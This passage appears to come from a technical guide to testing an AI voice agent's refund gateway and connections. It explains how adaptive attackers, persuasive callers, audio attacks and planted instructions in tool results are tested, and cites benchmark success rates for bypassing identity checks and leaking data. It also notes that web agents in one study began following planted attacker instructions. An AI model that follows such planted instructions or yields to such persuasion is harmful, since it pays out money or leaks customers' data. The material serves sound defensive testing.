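When a sequence breaks a property, the program removes events one at a time and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. Suppose that this process reduces a sequence of 60 events to five, all about the $80 lamp refund:

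| Time | Event | Correct gateway | Faulty gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Agent proposes $80 | Creates 4471-1, which expires at 14:10 | Same |
| 14:01 | Console reports the request on screen | Shown | Same |
| 14:09 | Supervisor 12 approves 4471-1 | Approved | Same |
| 14:09 | Database stalls before the payment step | Waits | Same |
| 14:11 | Database recovers | Marks the request expired | Pays $80 |

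The faulty gateway checks the expiry time when the supervisor clicks but not when it pays. Two obvious hand-written tests, one with a click before the deadline and one with a click after, would both pass. The random sequence exposed the fault because the deadline fell between the click and the payment.

These tests need no language model, so the shop can run thousands of sequences after every code change. They can still miss a fault, since the generator may never produce the sequence that reveals it. The test program should also calculate the expected state with its own code. If it calls the gateway's functions, any mistake in them will also appear in the expected state.

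The supervisor is part of the approval step too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes manipulation of the human approver among the controls to test. The shop can tell its supervisors that staged requests will sometimes appear in the queue, then add some that break a rule and should be refused, making sure the gateway never pays them. If supervisors approve many of them, the shop should change the screen or the workload before blaming the supervisors, because people approved many unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study.

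### Tests with several clients

Many faults appear only when two people use the system at once. The tester logs in as two customers and two supervisors and tries the following:

| Test | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two connections request $50 on one order at the same moment | One refund runs; the other request goes to a supervisor | Two automatic refunds |
| One supervisor approves a request while another refuses it | One final state; both screens show it | The screens disagree, or a refused request pays |
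| A manager reassigns a case while its transcript is open | First supervisor receives nothing more and can't steer | Updates continue, or the old permit works |
| Customer resumes a session in a second browser | Gateway closes the first connection | Both browsers send events into the session |

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tests whether agent sessions are self-contained by attempting to read and write another user's data. The shop can test reading by putting a unique invented phrase in one customer's order, then searching for it in everything the other customer receives, including the agent's speech. To test writing, it can change one session and check that the other's history, tools and limits stay the same.

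Timing faults occur only on some tries, so one clean result means little. If two simultaneous refunds both go through 2 per cent of the time, 100 tries can still miss it:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent chance of seeing no failure

The tests also need separate connections that send at the same time. According to PortSwigger, Turbo Intruder's default mode is unsuitable for these faults because it uses a single connection, but another mode opens several in parallel.

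### Audio tests

Most audio tests need the real model. The tester plays recorded customer requests, first alone and then with another sound, such as a bystander's request, a television or speech in another language. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark materials are public, use the same kind of comparison because a model's output can vary even when the input doesn't. Feeding recordings straight into the gateway makes a test easy to repeat, but the tester should also play some through a loudspeaker near a real microphone.

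In these tests, the gateway should issue the refusal. The model may propose a $200 refund because a guest asked for one, and the shop should record how often that happens. If the money moves without a supervisor's approval, or the agent reads out an address, the shop has a defect to fix before launch, even if it happened once in a thousand tries.

An attack can also fail because the model misheard it. In an example run in Microsoft's *Realtime Target*, a recording asks how to cut down a tree, and the model gives advice on cutting down on smoking. If that recording had contained an attack, a test that checked only whether the model obeyed would have counted the mistake as resistance. The tester should therefore keep each answer and exclude attempts the model misheard, or report them separately.

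Telephone tests use the shop's own test lines. The media bridge should refuse an unsigned webhook, a reused stream token, and a connection with no token. A call with a customer's number but no keypad code should get no private information. If the caller asks for a transfer to an outside number, the gateway should not dial.

### Output-timing tests

For these tests, the script takes the model's place again. It produces an answer with a forbidden sentence, such as a promise of an unapproved refund, at a known position, and the tester records the loudspeaker's output. Under the shop's short-buffer policy, the customer should hear none of that sentence. The tester repeats this with text arriving at the speed of speech and at four times that speed. If the first few words play, the gateway is releasing audio before it has the guardrail's result.

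The script can also stop halfway through the arguments of a refund call. The gateway should discard the fragments, and the test fails if any payment goes through. In another test, a simulated customer interrupts the agent before it states a condition. The log should record which words played and when, and the gateway should make the agent state the condition before the gateway accepts an answer.

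To test what a network observer could learn, the tester captures the encrypted traffic while the script sends captions of different lengths. If the packet sizes vary with the word lengths, the padding isn't working.

### Load tests

Load tests come last because they may crash the copy. The tester gradually adds unfinished logins, idle sessions and clients that stop reading, while one ordinary customer holds a conversation. The gateway should refuse or close the excess connections, and the customer should notice nothing.

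A memory limit gives the test a clear pass mark. If the shop allows each client ten seconds of undelivered speech, 1,000 slow readers should occupy no more than:

1,000 × 10 × 64,000 bytes = 640 megabytes

If memory keeps growing past that figure, the limit isn't working. The tester should also send a frame header that declares a payload far above the size limit, without sending the payload itself. PortSwigger describes a Java WebSocket implementation that ran out of memory and stopped accepting connections after receiving such a frame.

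The tester should repeat a few earlier refusal tests while the gateway is under load. An overloaded guardrail or database may respond too late, and the code may continue without the response. Refunds should wait or expire instead. The tester should also use up the model budget with simulated customers and check that new conversations then move to text chat or the human queue.

After these tests, the shop can try the agent on real conversations without letting it act. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls this shadow mode and recommends it partly because real workflows reveal problems that artificial tests miss. Shadow mode would show the shop how often the new checks refuse honest customers.

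### What a number of failed attacks proves

A scripted test of the gateway usually gives the same result each time, apart from timing faults. A model can refuse an unfair refund 50 times and grant it on the 51st, so tests of its judgement measure how often it decides correctly.

Suppose that 300 independent attempts to persuade the agent all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, the tester sets this to 5 per cent:

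(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1 per cent

If no attempts succeed, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. With one success in 300, it rises to about 1.6 per cent.

A rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but attackers can try again:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts

To hold that chance to 5 per cent, the shop would need a rate of about 0.05 per cent per attempt. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 5,840 attempts with no successes. At GPT-Live's price of $0.05 a minute, running each attempt as a three-minute conversation would cost about $876 in total for voice charges alone. The shop could afford that once, but probably not after every change to the instructions.

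Whether a 63 per cent success rate is acceptable depends on how much damage a successful attack can do. An undeserved refund costs the shop at most $50, and the limit on each customer's total stops the attacker from repeating it indefinitely. The same rate would be unacceptable for a tool that could transfer any amount to any account.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the tester runs 30 scripts ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given script, the test contains only 30 independent attempts. The upper limit is then about 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

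Adaptive attackers break the assumption more seriously. They learn from each refusal, drop what fails and repeat what nearly worked. Suppose that a tester tries 30 methods ten times each. One of them works 10 per cent of the time and the other 29 never do:

Chance that the tester sees no success: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

Chance that an attacker who uses the working method 100 times succeeds: 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ > 99.99 per cent

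The tester was right that the average rate over all 30 methods is only a third of a per cent, but an attacker doesn't choose methods at random. They can also practise on the same public model with their own account, where the shop's limits on attempts don't apply.

The tester should therefore adapt as well. The tester uses part of the budget to search for the best method, then measures how often that method works on fresh attempts. Counting the search attempts would bias the estimate, because the tester chose the method based on those results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth. It also advises teams to document the attackers' access and what counts as success, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

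### Aegis and voice-agent red teaming

*Aegis* is the closest public framework to the shop's persuasion tests. It simulates a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatcher, each with a database and tools. GPT-4o plays the attacker, using five personas, such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person. It makes ten attempts with each persona, adjusting to the agent's replies over up to ten turns per attempt.

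The study compared agents that could read customer records directly with agents that could only send queries to the database. The range covers the seven models tested:

| Attack | Success with direct access | Success with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Learning private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
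| Wasting the agent's time or resources | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The zero results support the shop's decision to restrict order lookups. If each zero comes from 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, judging from the count alone. The restriction is better evidence than the count, because a model can't read out a record it never receives. Access limits did little against callers who waste the agent's time, so the shop still needs its usage limits.

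The exact percentages deserve caution. Five personas with ten attempts each make 50 attempts per attack type, which agrees with the stated total of 250 per model. But a rate of 10.4 per cent would mean 5.2 successes out of 50, so some results must come from a different number of attempts. GPT-4o judged success by whether the agent complied in the transcripts, without checking what changed in the database. The tested models include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old.

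People were better than synthetic voices at getting past identity checks. A test that uses only software attackers may therefore underestimate that risk, so the shop should also have a few human testers phone the agent.

### What the available tools exercise

Burp Suite lets a tester intercept, change and resend WebSocket messages by hand. According to PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2024.5* (2024), Burp's automatic scanner can crawl sites that use WebSockets but doesn't scan the WebSocket traffic. A tester should assume this still holds unless the current documentation says otherwise. PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2025.8* improved support for streamed responses from AI applications, but over HTTP rather than WebSockets.

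Extensions fill some of the gap. Turbo Intruder can present a WebSocket as an ordinary HTTP endpoint for the scanner to test. Ward's *SocketSleuth* (2023) introduced another extension because Burp's WebSocket automation was limited. Ecosyste.ms' *SocketSleuth* lists a message repeater for authorization tests among the extension's features, which the shop could use to test its permission table. The free scanner ZAP has a script that looks for cross-site WebSocket hijacking, but ZAP's *WSTG-v42-CLNT-10* still marks it as alpha.

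The security blogger aretekzs noted that public reports contained almost no server-side flaws specific to WebSockets, and wondered whether the systems were secure or the tools were too weak to find the flaws. The agent products of 2025 and 2026 make weak tools a more plausible explanation, at least for missing origin and login checks.

To test prompts, the shop can use PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source kit, which can send text or audio to a live Realtime session. Because the server holds the conversation, PyRIT can't edit earlier turns, which rules out some of its multi-turn attacks. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target* describes the result as audio and transcripts. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says PyRIT's attacks can also be scored on tool calls, but the shop would have to collect those from its gateway. PyRIT has a WebSocket connector for Microsoft Copilot but apparently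 none for arbitrary WebSocket servers, so the shop would need to write its own. The book also mentions the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which runs an agent with tools in a sandbox.

Suites for text agents cover planted instructions most thoroughly. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security cases in settings such as email and banking, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). It also measures whether the agent still does its job, which is essential. The survey also describes WASP, a suite for web agents. The WASP paper attributes much of the agents' security to incompetence. The agents began to follow the attacker's instructions but couldn't complete them, so a more capable model might carry out the attack.

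Other suites focus on tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions on 45 live MCP servers, and MSB, which has 2,000 cases across 405 tools. *SafeClawBench* (2026) includes 100 cases where tool results contain instructions, which are the closest match to a planted sentence in a parcel record.

| Tool or suite | What it exercises | WebSocket support | Audio support | What the shop must add |
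|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite with extensions | Handshakes and messages | Yes, mostly manual | Only as message data | Its own permission rules |
| OWASP testing guide | Origin, TLS, login, input | Manual steps | No | Event order and approvals |
| ZAP | Hijacking; random message changes | Yes; hijacking script is alpha | Only as message data | Its own permission rules |
| PyRIT | Single and multi-turn prompts | OpenAI Realtime and Copilot | Yes, for Realtime | A gateway connector and tool-call records |
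| AgentDojo, MCPTox, MSB | Text agents with tools | Doesn't test the connection | No | Spoken versions of the cases |
| *Aegis* | Persuasive callers | Doesn't test the connection | Yes | Its own tools and human callers |
| AudioAgentSecurity | Hidden or confusing sound | Doesn't test the connection | Yes | Its own gateway and microphones |

None of these appears to test whether an approval applies to the exact call a person saw. The shop has to write those tests itself, but most of the work is already done because it has the state machine.

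### Coverage by attacker position

The table matches the plan to the seven attacker positions. "None" means that none of the tools and suites compared above covers the position.

| Attacker | Tests in the plan | Known flaws and the test that would have caught them | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website in the browser | Inventory, handshake | Handshake: Claude Code, ClawJacked, Cline Kanban, AutoGen Studio. Outgoing connections: OpenClaw's token leak | Burp, ZAP and OWASP for handshakes; none for outgoing leaks |
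| Malicious customer | Event permissions, approvals, several clients, load | Event permissions: CoreBreak, with tool calls that no model turn produced | Burp for messages; *Aegis* for persuasion; none for approvals |
| Someone within earshot or on the line | Audio | Audio: the hidden command on the Doubao phone | AudioAgentSecurity; *Aegis* for callers |
| Author of content | Handshake markers, staged requests to supervisors | Handshake markers: OpenClaw's logs | AgentDojo for text agents; none for a misled supervisor |
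| Tool or model server | Event permissions in both directions | Events sent to the page: Open WebUI | MCPTox and MSB for tool servers; none for model servers |
| Another program on the machine | Inventory, handshake from a local program | Handshake without a credential: OpenClaw's local settings flaw | None |
| Network observer | Inventory for TLS, output timing | Packet sizes: Whisper Leak, in text chats | OWASP for TLS; none for voice sessions |

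There is no public test for the local programs row, but the shop can write one in an afternoon. The tester runs one small program under the supervisor's account and another under a different account, and each tries to connect to the helper with forged headers. The helper should refuse both unless they have its secret. The tester should also check the permissions on the file that holds the secret, because if the first program can read it, the supervisor's account is still exposed even though the handshake test passes.
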